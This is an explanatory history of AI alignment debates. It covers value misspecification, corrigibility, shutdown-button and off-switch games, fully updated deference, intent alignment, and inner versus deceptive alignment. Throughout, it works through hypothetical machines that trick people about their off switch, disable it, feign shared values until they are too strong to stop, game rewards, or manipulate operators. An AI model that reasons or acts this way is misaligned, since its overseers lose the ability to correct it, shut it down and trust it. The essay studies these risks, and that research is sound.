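Loosemore's alternative was a "swarm relaxation" system, made of a great many small elements rather than a single goal statement. The elements influence one another through weak constraints, such as a tendency for one to switch off when another is on, and they keep changing until they satisfy as many constraints as possible. The same process would produce both the machine's thoughts and its motives, so no single badly written line could ruin the system. The idea came from connectionism, the study of networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons.

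A rough example with invented numbers shows why he thought this would be safer. Suppose the drip's effect on pleasure counts 10 points in its favour, while the public's protests, people's refusal to consent, the programmers' objections and the usual meaning of "happiness" count 4 points each against it. A machine that scores only pleasure gives the plan 10 and goes ahead, while one that scores everything gives it 10 − 16 = −6 and rejects it. If the designers forgot one of the four objections, the total would still be −2, so the remaining three would be enough to reject the plan. Loosemore expected explicit scores to play little part in a real system of this kind, but he thought many considerations together could make up for a missing one in the same way.

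The protection is weaker if the machine can change the facts it weighs. It might first alter people's brains so that they consent and stop protesting, and the programmers no longer object. Only the usual meaning of "happiness" then counts against the plan, which scores 10 − 4 = 6. To prevent this, the machine also needs constraints on how it may obtain people's agreement. Many constraints make a single mistake less likely to be fatal, but they still have to cover the right things.

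Loosemore pointed out that nobody had ever built a general intelligence of the logical type, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed in the form of people. This was good evidence that intelligence does not require a written utility function, but poor evidence that a machine without one would be safe, since people do terrible things to one another. Bensinger had remarked that most humans with unlimited power would end up harming humanity without meaning to.

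Loosemore posted a longer version of the symposium paper on LessWrong in 2015 as *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. He had originally predicted that a badly designed machine would "make itself safe", but now predicted only that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

### Is the gap a mistake?

One reader of *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* complained that Loosemore was repeating his old errors, such as attributing good intentions to the machine. Loosemore replied that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, had just published an article titled "The Danger of Good Intentions". Another commenter said that MIRI's writers had never claimed their machine was infallible, only that it had the wrong goal. Loosemore called this a bare denial that repeated a claim he had just argued was incoherent.

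He defended the term in a thread called *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*. He wrote that he had invented it to sum up a claim made by Yudkowsky and others, that the AI would know of overwhelming evidence that an action conflicted with the goal supposed to justify it, and would ignore that evidence. He added that when he asked Omohundro at the symposium, Omohundro accepted without hesitation that all the machines they were discussing had this property.

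But the machine can go ahead with the drips without ignoring any evidence. Whether the protests show that it has made a mistake depends on its goal. If the goal is to raise dopamine levels, the protests show that people are angry, but not whether the drips will raise their dopamine. The machine can accept that its reasoning is fallible, check its chemistry ten times and still find that the plan works.

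Now suppose that its goal is to do whatever its programmers meant by "make people happy", and it starts out 90 per cent sure that they meant something like the drips. Suppose it would expect a protest like this 1 per cent of the time if it was right about them and 99 per cent of the time if it was wrong. After the protest, the probability that it was right falls to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

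This machine has an excellent reason to stop because its goal makes the protest relevant, much as in Dewey's value learners. It knows no more about people than the first machine did, and it reasons no better.

A gap between a system's goal and its makers' intent is plainly an error to the makers, but a system that notices the gap would treat it as an error only if its goal refers to what they intended, or if something else in its design makes the difference matter to it. Fallibility gives the system a reason to correct beliefs that lead to bad predictions, but not to replace a goal that works exactly as coded.

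One of Loosemore's reasons for the machine to doubt itself still holds despite this reply. If the goal contains an abstract symbol such as "happiness", and the code doesn't specify what it refers to, the machine has to interpret it. It can then be wrong about its own goal, and human protests may help to correct it. The reply is much stronger for goals defined in terms of dopamine or facial expressions, though even those may need some interpretation as the machine's model of the world changes. Loosemore was therefore right that an intelligent machine could not treat every word in its goal as clear, but he did not show that it would interpret the unclear ones according to what its makers had in mind.

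The 2015 discussion also went further into how the machine would detect the conflict. One commenter wrote that for a program to report that its goal contradicts its picture of the world, something in its source code has to compare the two. Another answered that this assumes a goal system separate from everything the machine knows, and that a machine without that division would need no extra part to make the comparison.

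One participant thought the two sides had different ideas of what a goal is. The Institute's defenders expected a goal to contain all its details, as if someone had written "make humans happy" and attached a petabyte of information about what that meant. Loosemore thought of a goal as an outline, and expected the machine to fill in the details by asking people. A machine with a complete but faulty goal can understand its makers' complaints and carry on, while a machine with an outline needs those complaints to find out what to do. The same participant objected to saying, whenever a machine misbehaves, that its behavior must have been its goal, because that would mean a program that crashes had the goal of crashing.

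Loosemore said that every AI developer he had talked to, including all those at the symposium, would refuse to build a real system around a utility function and a stack of goals. Muehlhauser and Helm had openly assumed a goal system of roughly that kind. Loosemore's complaint is therefore fairer as a criticism of their assumption than as a proof that their machine was incoherent. If nobody was going to build that machine, its dangers were a poor guide to those of the machines people would build. The large neural networks of the 2020s were closer to the connectionist tradition he favoured than to the logical one.

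Having proposed a machine that would consult a mass of context before acting, Loosemore thought the burden of proof had shifted, and he challenged the Institute's defenders to describe any way it could fail. A commenter on his essay answered that the existing scenarios were only illustrations. Designers could probably guard against any one of them, but there would be many more, and nobody could list them all by imagining exotic disasters. The commenter granted that Loosemore was making a broader claim, that some features of AI would tend to make it careful in general. But Loosemore had only sketched his alternative, and he admitted in the discussion that he had not given enough detail to explain how it would correct itself. He had also compared the field to aviation at the stage of flapping-wing contraptions, which was a reason to distrust any confident prediction, including his own, about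 how future machines would behave.

### Which machines Bensinger's reply covers

Bensinger's argument about the seed depends on the assumptions that programmers write the goal by hand and that they have to do so before the machine understands them. Without these assumptions, several of his seven difficulties become much smaller. If the machine had learned what people mean while its makers could still change its goal, they would not need to write out a theory of meaning. They could try to build the goal from what the machine had learned.

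Phil Goetz, an AI researcher who took part in the 2013 discussion, came close to suggesting this. He thought "human pleasure" was too complicated to define formally, so the AI ought to work out its meaning for itself. He thought an instruction in ordinary language could fail less badly than a formal definition, which a single mistake could ruin completely. He guessed that the worst result would resemble Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots protect people so thoroughly that they have nothing left to do.

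Bensinger replied that the machine would still have to turn the words into an internal representation, so the extra step might only add another place for something to go wrong. Another reader argued that a machine told to follow its own understanding of an English sentence would have a motive to misunderstand it in whatever way was easiest to satisfy. Someone else pointed out that the machine would judge any change to its understanding by its present understanding, and so would normally reject the change.

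Goetz also thought that a copy of a human mind would count as an AI, and that people plainly do not follow requests the way a logical program would. A critic answered that people respond sensibly to requests because they tend to care what the other person wants, not because their minds are informal. This is also Bensinger's point, and it applies even if nobody writes the machine's goal by hand. Anyone who wants a machine to use its understanding to respond sensibly still has to make it care what people want, whether by writing code or by some other method.

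A commenter who returned to Bensinger's essay in 2023 thought that such a method now existed, called constitutional AI. Anthropic had trained a language model by having it criticise and revise its own answers according to a written list of principles. The system's ability to understand ethics had helped to change how the whole system behaved, without having to read the programmers' minds. Bensinger had thought it at least as hard to program an AI to understand "Be Friendly" as to program friendliness into it directly. Here the model first gained that understanding from ordinary text, and the developers used it while they could still retrain the model.

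The example undermines the claim that a machine's understanding must arrive too late to help. But it does not show that a machine trained this way cares about the principles, since the machine could learn to give answers that fit them for some other reason. The same commenter suggested changing "doesn't care" to "might not care" in Bensinger's title.

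## From writing down values to following intent, 2014 to 2019

In 2014, while Loosemore was still arguing with the Institute's defenders, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought their worry to readers far beyond LessWrong. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for a result that satisfies a machine's final goal but defeats its programmers' purpose. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine might paralyse their faces in permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to touch facial muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it might put electrodes in people's pleasure centres, or copy their minds into a computer and replay a minute of drugged bliss for ever.

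Bostrom then imagined a reader protesting that a superintelligence must realise nobody meant this. He answered that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care what they meant only insofar as that helped it achieve its own goal. It might find out what they wanted so that it could pretend to want the same until it was too strong to stop.

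The machine in this passage has its understanding only once it is finished, but the programmers have to define happiness much earlier. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it through other human concepts only postpones the problem. Bostrom pointed out that the definition must ultimately be expressed in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

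He put more hope in indirect methods, and drew on Dewey's 2011 model of an agent that learns its values. Suppose someone describes a set of values on paper, seals the paper in an envelope, and gives a machine the goal of realising whatever the paper describes. The machine can't open the envelope, but it can guess what the paper says from what it knows about the writer. As it learns more, its understanding of what the goal requires improves, while the goal stays the same.

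Quanta Magazine's sceptical 2022 column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* credits Bostrom's book with making this view of AI prominent. It also criticises most such discussions for imagining a superintelligence without humanlike common sense. That is only half true of Bostrom's machine, which knows what a sensible person would know but has no motive to act on it. The column's other objection, that a machine's goals might have to develop through its upbringing, is close to Wang's.

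### Why understanding would not be enough

In *The Value Learning Problem* (2015), Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its director later that year, turned Bostrom's point into a list of research problems. He observed that people who learn why natural selection made sex pleasurable do not conclude that contraception is wrong. A machine might likewise understand what its makers intended without acting on it, so they would have to design it to act on their intentions.

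The first version's abstract, from January 2015, mentioned only the poor fit between what people intend and what they formally specify. A workshop accepted a revised version in 2016, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015). The revised abstract was more explicit that a machine could be intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

Soares used Hibbard's smile-recognising machine to explain why leaving something out of a goal can have extreme results. Possible futures differ in how many smiling human-shaped things they contain, how large these things are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, the smiling things have been people about two metres tall who matter a great deal. But the material in ten people would also make 700,000 smiling figures weighing a gram each. A machine whose goal specifies only the number has no reason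 to keep size and moral worth near their usual values, and it isn't twisting the goal's meaning when it changes them.

Nobody can write a rule that picks out cats in a video, but a program can learn to recognise them from labelled examples. Soares thought a machine might learn values similarly, and described several things that could go wrong. Suppose its makers teach it to produce diamond by labelling carbon atoms that are bonded to four others. The machine later adopts a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. If it can't identify carbon atoms in the new theory, its goal no longer refers to anything it can produce. A machine may also ask its makers the wrong questions about their examples. It could spend two weeks asking whether happy people need a certain kind of wind or altitude, and its makers may lose interest before it asks whether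 happy people need brains.

A machine with a good model of people could guess that they care more about brains than breezes. Soares therefore considered a "do what I mean" design, in which programmers would mark one part of the machine's model of the world as its operator, add rules for extracting the operator's preferences, and have the machine rate outcomes by those preferences. This design resembles the machine Loosemore thought sensible developers would build. The difficulties Soares saw were in the rules for extracting preferences.

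In one example, the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life nicer. If the machine learns only which experiences the operator likes, it may abandon the friend and lie. Changing the operator's preferences may also be easier for it than satisfying them. Forbidding it to influence the operator would not work, since even a question influences the person who answers it.

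A machine that works out the meaning of its own goal may favour a meaning that is easy to satisfy, as one of Bensinger's readers had warned. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* contrasts this machine with one whose only goal is to predict what people mean by "chocolate bar", which does better at its goal by getting the meaning right.

### Letting people correct the machine

Makers who could not expect to get all this right would want to be able to fix it afterwards. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates with correction. Such a machine would tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and would not deceive or manipulate them. It would repair any safety measure that broke, or at least tell them about it. Any new machine it built would be corrigible too.

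Omohundro had argued that an ordinary utility maximiser has a reason to protect its goal. It still has that reason if it learns that its programmers meant to give it a different goal. Soares and his colleagues compared adding penalties for deception to fitting a refrigerator to a toaster that burns bread. The penalties don't remove the machine's reason to protect its goal, so it will look for ways of misleading people that the penalties don't cover.

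They studied the problem in miniature through a machine with a shutdown button. It maximises an ordinary goal as long as nobody presses the button, and gets points for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is how many points to give it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal operation is worth 100 points, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and tricking people costs 5 points:

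- If shutting down is worth 50, doing nothing about the button is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85. Tricking people into leaving it alone is worth 95, so the machine does that.
- If shutting down is worth 150, doing nothing is worth 115. Tricking people into pressing the button is worth 145, and the machine might behave alarmingly to make them do it.
- If shutting down is worth exactly 100, neither trick is worth its cost.

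Armstrong devised a technique that adjusts the points for shutdown as circumstances change, so that the machine's expected total is always the same whether or not someone presses the button. Soares and his colleagues proved that such a machine would shut down on command and would give up nothing to make a press more or less likely. But it would also give up nothing to keep the button useful. If it wrote software for heavy machinery on a building site, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop when someone pressed the button.

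The machine also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the machine, assuming no press, values this plan at 10. Soares and his colleagues thought better reasoning about cause and effect might fix this fault, but they had no remedy for the neglected machinery, and concluded that the shutdown problem was wide open.

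They also considered making the machine uncertain about its goal, but doubted that this would help. Suppose its makers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, expecting that they can complain if it does something alarming. It would have a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people.

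### Robots that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought uncertainty was much more promising. Researchers already had a method called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, described two flaws in using this method to give robots human values. A robot that watched its owner get coffee in the morning and adopted the owner's goal would want coffee for itself, when the owner wants it to fetch some. The method also assumes that people act as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants a robot to learn will explain and demonstrate.

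Their alternative is a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot always aims at the human's reward, and it has to work out from the human's behavior what that requires.

In one of their examples, the players make paperclips and staples. The human can make two items, while the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot starts with no idea of θ and sees two paperclips, it learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average guess becomes 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a sign of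 near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on their own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Yudkowsky had called Friendly AI a problem of communication in 2008, and in this model both sides had a reason to communicate.

The same researchers then applied the idea to Omohundro's worry about machines that resist being unplugged. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot considering an action without knowing how much the human will like it. The robot can disable its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

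Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting a well-informed human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will allow the action only if it is good.

The robot therefore leaves its switch alone. Its goal is to achieve what the human wants, not to obey, and the human's decision to press the switch is evidence about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the human pressed the switch at random, a press would carry no information and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for one.

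Human mistakes weaken the result. If the human in the example judges correctly with probability *q*, deferring is worth 14q − 8, and the robot does better by switching itself off once *q* falls below about 0.57. A robot that expects its action to be good may act without deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

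Even a small chance of misunderstanding a human's answer can lead a confident robot to act without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because Rob would not book in the one case in ten in which she dislikes the hotel. If Rob mishears her answer 2 per cent of the time, asking is worth only about 39.7, so Rob books without asking. Neth adds that the theorem assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally avoid information that could mislead it.

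Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated doubts defers more but does less for its owner, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. At the other extreme, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that a robot with no uncertainty will interfere with its off switch if people reason imperfectly.

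### When the machine has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the robot in their game can learn about the human's wishes only from the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study the human, and then decide for itself. The page *Problem of fully updated deference* on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, makes this the main objection to the whole approach.

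In the earlier example, suppose the human judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. Deferring is then worth 14 × 0.9 − 8 = 4.6. The robot expects that after a year of watching people, it could judge correctly 99 per cent of the time. Disabling the switch, watching for a year and then deciding is worth 14 × 0.99 − 8 = 5.86. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch before it has finished learning, as long as it can foresee that it will judge better than the human.

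This would be good for people if the robot learned what they want. But it learns by a rule that its makers wrote, and a bad rule can lead it to the wrong conclusion however much it observes. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks them which colour that is, and once they answer, it no longer needs them. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had already constructed cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command.

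Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in replies that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell thought the paperclip machine misrepresented his proposal, because only a programmer who had ruled out every other human wish from the start could produce it. He argued that a machine that began with a broad range of possibilities would be cautious, ask permission and keep observing. Even if its final goal were very slightly wrong, people who got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had would probably be far better off than without the machine. He also rejected the complaint that a learning rule merely moves the problem up a level. He compared it to writing down a method for finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, which is real progress for someone who can't find the answer in their head.

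Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thought that every rule anyone knew how to state would settle on something far from what people value, and that a machine using such a rule would then refuse to let people edit it. People couldn't correct a machine with a perfect rule either, though they would never need to.

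So uncertainty gives a machine a reason to listen to people only while it expects to learn more from them than it could find out alone. That period may be long and useful, particularly for machines too weak to resist correction anyway. For a superintelligence, the makers' safety depends on the rule for inferring values from evidence, which Dewey had left open. Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far the inferred values would be from human values, and how much harm a small error would do.

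### How "Friendly AI" became "alignment"

The change of name took about two years. MIRI released its work on corrigibility in October 2014 with an announcement, *New paper* (2014), and its researchers still introduced the topic to LessWrong as a subfield of Friendly AI research. In November, Russell called for AI provably aligned with human values in an online discussion. By the end of the year MIRI had a technical agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, which it later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The later version, by Soares and Fallenstein, treats value specification as one topic alongside reliable and error-tolerant designs.

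In 2016 the Berkeley group presented its game as a formal definition of the "value alignment problem". That year MIRI's researchers also applied the new term "alignment" to the machine learning systems of the time. Taylor et al. (2016) asked how to get such a system to look for a cure for Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic, such as covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories. The term "Friendly AI" remained in older essays and forum discussions, but by then researchers in both groups were writing about alignment.

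The new name left open what a machine should be aligned with. Yudkowsky had wanted a Friendly AI to serve all of humanity, and Soares still hoped that a powerful system would act for everyone, not just its operators. Later definitions often referred to a single user. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". They proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback, then training an agent to earn that reward. Leike's co-authors included Legg, who had debated happy faces with Yudkowsky in 2008.

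### Trying to do what the operator wants

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition of alignment in his April 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He wrote that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. People later called this "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses of the term.

Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not realise that the operator would mind it. In his example, the AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counted this AI as aligned because it is trying to do what the operator wants, even though it is wrong about what that is. He meant alignment to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability.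 Under DeepMind's definition, which concerns an agent's behaviour, the same shopping trip would be a failure of alignment.

Christiano's definition separates whether an AI is trying to do what people want from whether it knows what they want, two questions that early writers had often mixed together. If Loosemore's Maverick Nanny is trying to give people what they want and believes a dopamine drip is the answer, it is aligned but incompetent. Bensinger's genie knows what people want but is trying to do something else, so it is unaligned.

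The definition also spares the makers from having to write down what the operator values, because an aligned AI will try to find out. It would consider how much the choice of fruit matters and how sure it is, and ask if the question seems worth the operator's time. As it became more capable, it would make fewer mistakes about what the operator wants. But a misunderstanding could still be disastrous if a powerful system acted on it before anyone noticed, and Christiano did not claim that alignment would prevent every catastrophe. He also admitted that the definition was imprecise. Somebody would still have to say what it means for a machine to try, and find out whether a particular machine was trying.

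### Two places for a goal to go wrong

By this time researchers in ordinary machine learning had begun to describe the problem in their own terms. In 2016 Amodei, then at Google, was first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which discussed accidents that could happen with systems much like existing ones. Its arguments did not assume an intelligence explosion or even a very capable machine.

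Its main example is a cleaning robot. The designers might give the robot a flawed objective. If they reward it only for moving a box across a room, it may knock over a vase, because the objective doesn't cover vases. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its cameras. Or they might have a good objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, since nobody has time to inspect every room. Other accidents come from the way the robot learns. It might try out a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits it learned in an office into a factory, where they are dangerous.

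The vase and the cameras are modest versions of the Institute's old examples, and similar failures soon occurred in practice. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and it never finished the race. Its designers had rewarded it for points, so it had not misunderstood an order to win.

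Even a good objective might not be enough. Training repeatedly adjusts a system's internal settings, keeping changes that improve its score. In a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that if this process produces a system that plans towards a goal of its own, that goal has been selected only for producing good scores during training and may differ from the training objective. They therefore distinguished "outer alignment", the match between the training objective and what the designers want, from "inner alignment", the match between the training objective and the goal the trained system pursues.

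Suppose designers want a clean floor and reward a robot for exactly that. The robot might instead learn the goal of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. In training, the only dust is on the floor, so the robot cleans it well. In someone's home, it finds a potted plant and vacuums up the soil. The designers specified the right goal, but the robot learned a different one that called for the same actions in training. Hubinger and colleagues compared this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who want food, love and sex, and who use contraception. Soares had used nearly the same comparison to make a different point, that understanding where one's desires came from does not change them.

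Most of the disputes of 2011 to 2013 were about outer alignment. Muehlhauser and Helm's pleasure maximiser and Bensinger's genie both do exactly what their written goals require, and the fault is in the goals the programmers wrote. These writers could largely ignore inner alignment because they imagined a machine that chose its actions by consulting an explicit utility function, so the goal it pursued was the goal in its code.

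Some of the earlier arguments did concern something like the inner problem before it had a name. One reader told Loosemore that an AI which claims to have goal X and then violates it must have had goal Z all along, and the dust-loving robot fits that description. Wang had also expected an adaptive machine to end up with goals its designers did not choose. Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard, that "human smiles" and "anything smile-shaped" fit the same examples, involves both the inner and outer problems. The recogniser has learned the wrong concept from good examples, which is an inner fault. But Hibbard wanted to use the recogniser's output as the reward for a more powerful machine, and that machine would be given the wrong objective, which is an outer fault.

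By 2017 MIRI was describing both tasks. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, by Matthew Barnett, quotes a talk in which Soares said the critical work was mostly designing a good process for learning values and making sure that the part of the machine that chooses actions was "correctly hooked up" to the result. The second task might take a few lines of code in a hand-written program, but nobody writes those lines in a trained neural network, and designers can't find out its goal by reading its source code.

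A system's behavior may not reveal its goal either. Hubinger and colleagues described "deceptive alignment", in which a system has a goal of its own, knows what its designers are training it to do, and realizes that they will change it if it does anything else. It therefore does what they want until training is over. Bostrom had imagined a machine with a badly written goal that studied its programmers' wishes so that it could pretend to share them, but deceptive alignment could arise even if the designers had written the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues gave no real example, and whether training would produce such a system was a question for experiments.

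## The dispute over what the early writers had claimed, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. It usually did what its users meant and gave reasonable answers to moral questions, so some people concluded that MIRI's writers had been wrong to expect machines to carry out requests in harmful ways that people hadn't intended. The writers answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people wanted, and that the hard part was making it care.

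Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, thought this answer was true but incomplete. His argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, from October 2023, has four steps:

1. MIRI's writers expected a superintelligence to understand human values.
2. They still thought people would struggle to produce an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Getting an AI to care about that function was a further difficulty.
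3. GPT-4 can rate outcomes nearly that well, and anyone can ask it for its ratings.
4. Such a function is therefore easier to get than MIRI's writers had suggested, and they should be somewhat more hopeful about alignment.

Barnett's third step depends on the difference between understanding human values and supplying a function that others can use to rate outcomes by those values. A machine might know exactly what people want but lie about it or stay silent, and then nobody could use its knowledge to build anything. With such a function, a programmer can describe an outcome, get a rating and use it to train or direct another system. Barnett expected later models that handle images as well as text to rate outcomes about as reliably as a person. He also counted the fact that GPT-4 generally did what its users intended as evidence for his argument. But he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about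 human values or had completely solved even this part of the problem.

### What MIRI's texts required

Barnett had good evidence that MIRI's writers thought the function would be hard to get. Soares had warned in his work on value learning that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out many other things Mickey cared about. An Arbital page said that aiming for an AI built for one limited task, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

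Bensinger, by then MIRI's head of communications, went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He thought Soares's warning concerned a different task, in which programmers look inside an AI, find the part that represents a person's preferences and connect it to the AI's goals. A chatbot that answers moral questions does not do this for them. He said the cauldron story was about how hard it is to write down even a simple goal that a machine can safely pursue to the limit, not whether the broom understands English. But he took the confusion as a sign that the example might not be very useful.

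One commenter was not satisfied with this. MIRI's writers had repeatedly said that nobody knew how to give a general AI an ordinary, limited task without it wanting to take over the world. The commenter thought GPT-4 was roughly a general AI and was plainly doing ordinary tasks, so anyone who had held MIRI's view should change it.

How much GPT-4 proves depends on how good the function has to be. Barnett set the standard at an ordinary person's judgement, and supported this with Yudkowsky's essay on wishes, which says that all the judgements a wish must capture are in the wisher's own brain. He could also cite Yudkowsky's later remark that he would settle for an AI that didn't kill everyone, whatever else it got wrong. But Barnett also quoted an Arbital page that sets a much higher standard. It describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our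 true intended notion of value". The page says that such a function "probably solves the whole problem", which in context most naturally means the problem of identifying values, not all of alignment.

### Prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He had always distinguished shaping an AI's preferences from giving it accurate beliefs, which he thought was straightforward in theory. He compared an AI's knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. Good bearings would help, but the lack of them is not why people have failed to build one.

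This answered a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. Soares and Bensinger also at first thought he was saying that MIRI had expected AIs not to understand people. Barnett complained about this and later added a paragraph to clarify his meaning. One reader admitted skimming past the distinction, partly because so much of the rest sounded like the familiar accusation.

A commenter then restated the dispute in terms that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. In this version, MIRI holds that an AI is very unlikely to end up with human values by chance because those values are complex. Barnett holds that a very short instruction can now point to roughly the right values, because a program can query GPT about what is good.

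Writing out a goal can take far more bits than pointing to it. If a goal takes 1,000 bits to write out, a random string of that length has one chance in 2^1,000 of matching it. If 20 bits are enough to point to it, the chance is about one in a million. But a participant in a later discussion pointed out that even a fairly simple goal is unlikely to turn up by chance, so designers need some way to steer the AI towards the goal they want, whether it is simple or complex. Complexity makes this harder only if longer goals are harder to steer towards, and a reliable pointer might remove that extra difficulty.

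One defender of MIRI's position argued that preferences are harder to teach than facts because reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs. An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and its mistakes will show, but an AI can fail to value human welfare without being any worse at chemistry.

Another commenter objected that training can also correct wrong values. If developers penalise a system for acting on the wrong values in half of its training examples, training pushes it to learn good conduct as strongly as facts. The defender replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it comes to want digits of pi instead, but believes that making diamonds is currently the best way to get them. It would behave exactly as its trainers wish, so training would not correct its goal.

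The reply shows that a system can behave well in training and still have a bad goal, but not that training usually produces such a system. The objector thought it wouldn't, because developers control what they reward and can give more detailed feedback as the system improves. For example, a system that has learned not to lie can then learn the exceptions.

### Concepts that survive strong optimisation

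Soares was unimpressed by GPT-4's moral answers for a different reason. He said the hard part of specifying values was finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", so that the results stay good even when a superintelligence pursues them as far as it can. Knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and her car has a flat tyre was, he said, never part of that difficulty.

A rating function that is good enough for a person comparing a few plans could be ruinous when a machine searches through many. Suppose that one plan in every 10,000 is disastrous but gets the function's top score. Someone who considers ten plans has about a 0.1 per cent chance of coming across such a plan. A machine that searches through a million will find about a hundred of them, and it may well choose one because they have the top score.

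Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such concepts either. Soares thought they could not, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligence could use. He thought careful enough people might do so indirectly, by describing a procedure such as Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. When Barnett asked him to predict what future models would be unable to do, Soares suggested training one only on text up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like extrapolated volition. He also thought a superintelligence that followed GPT's picture of a human would be worse than one that followed a careful human, because small flaws in the picture would compound as the superintelligence reflected on its values.

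Barnett thought this standard was inconsistent with MIRI's other advice. Yudkowsky had said he would rather enhance human intelligence, or copy alignment researchers into computers, than build an AI from scratch, but the enhanced or copied people would not start with superhuman moral judgement. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky expected greater intelligence to improve their judgement, and saw the plan as the least bad option.

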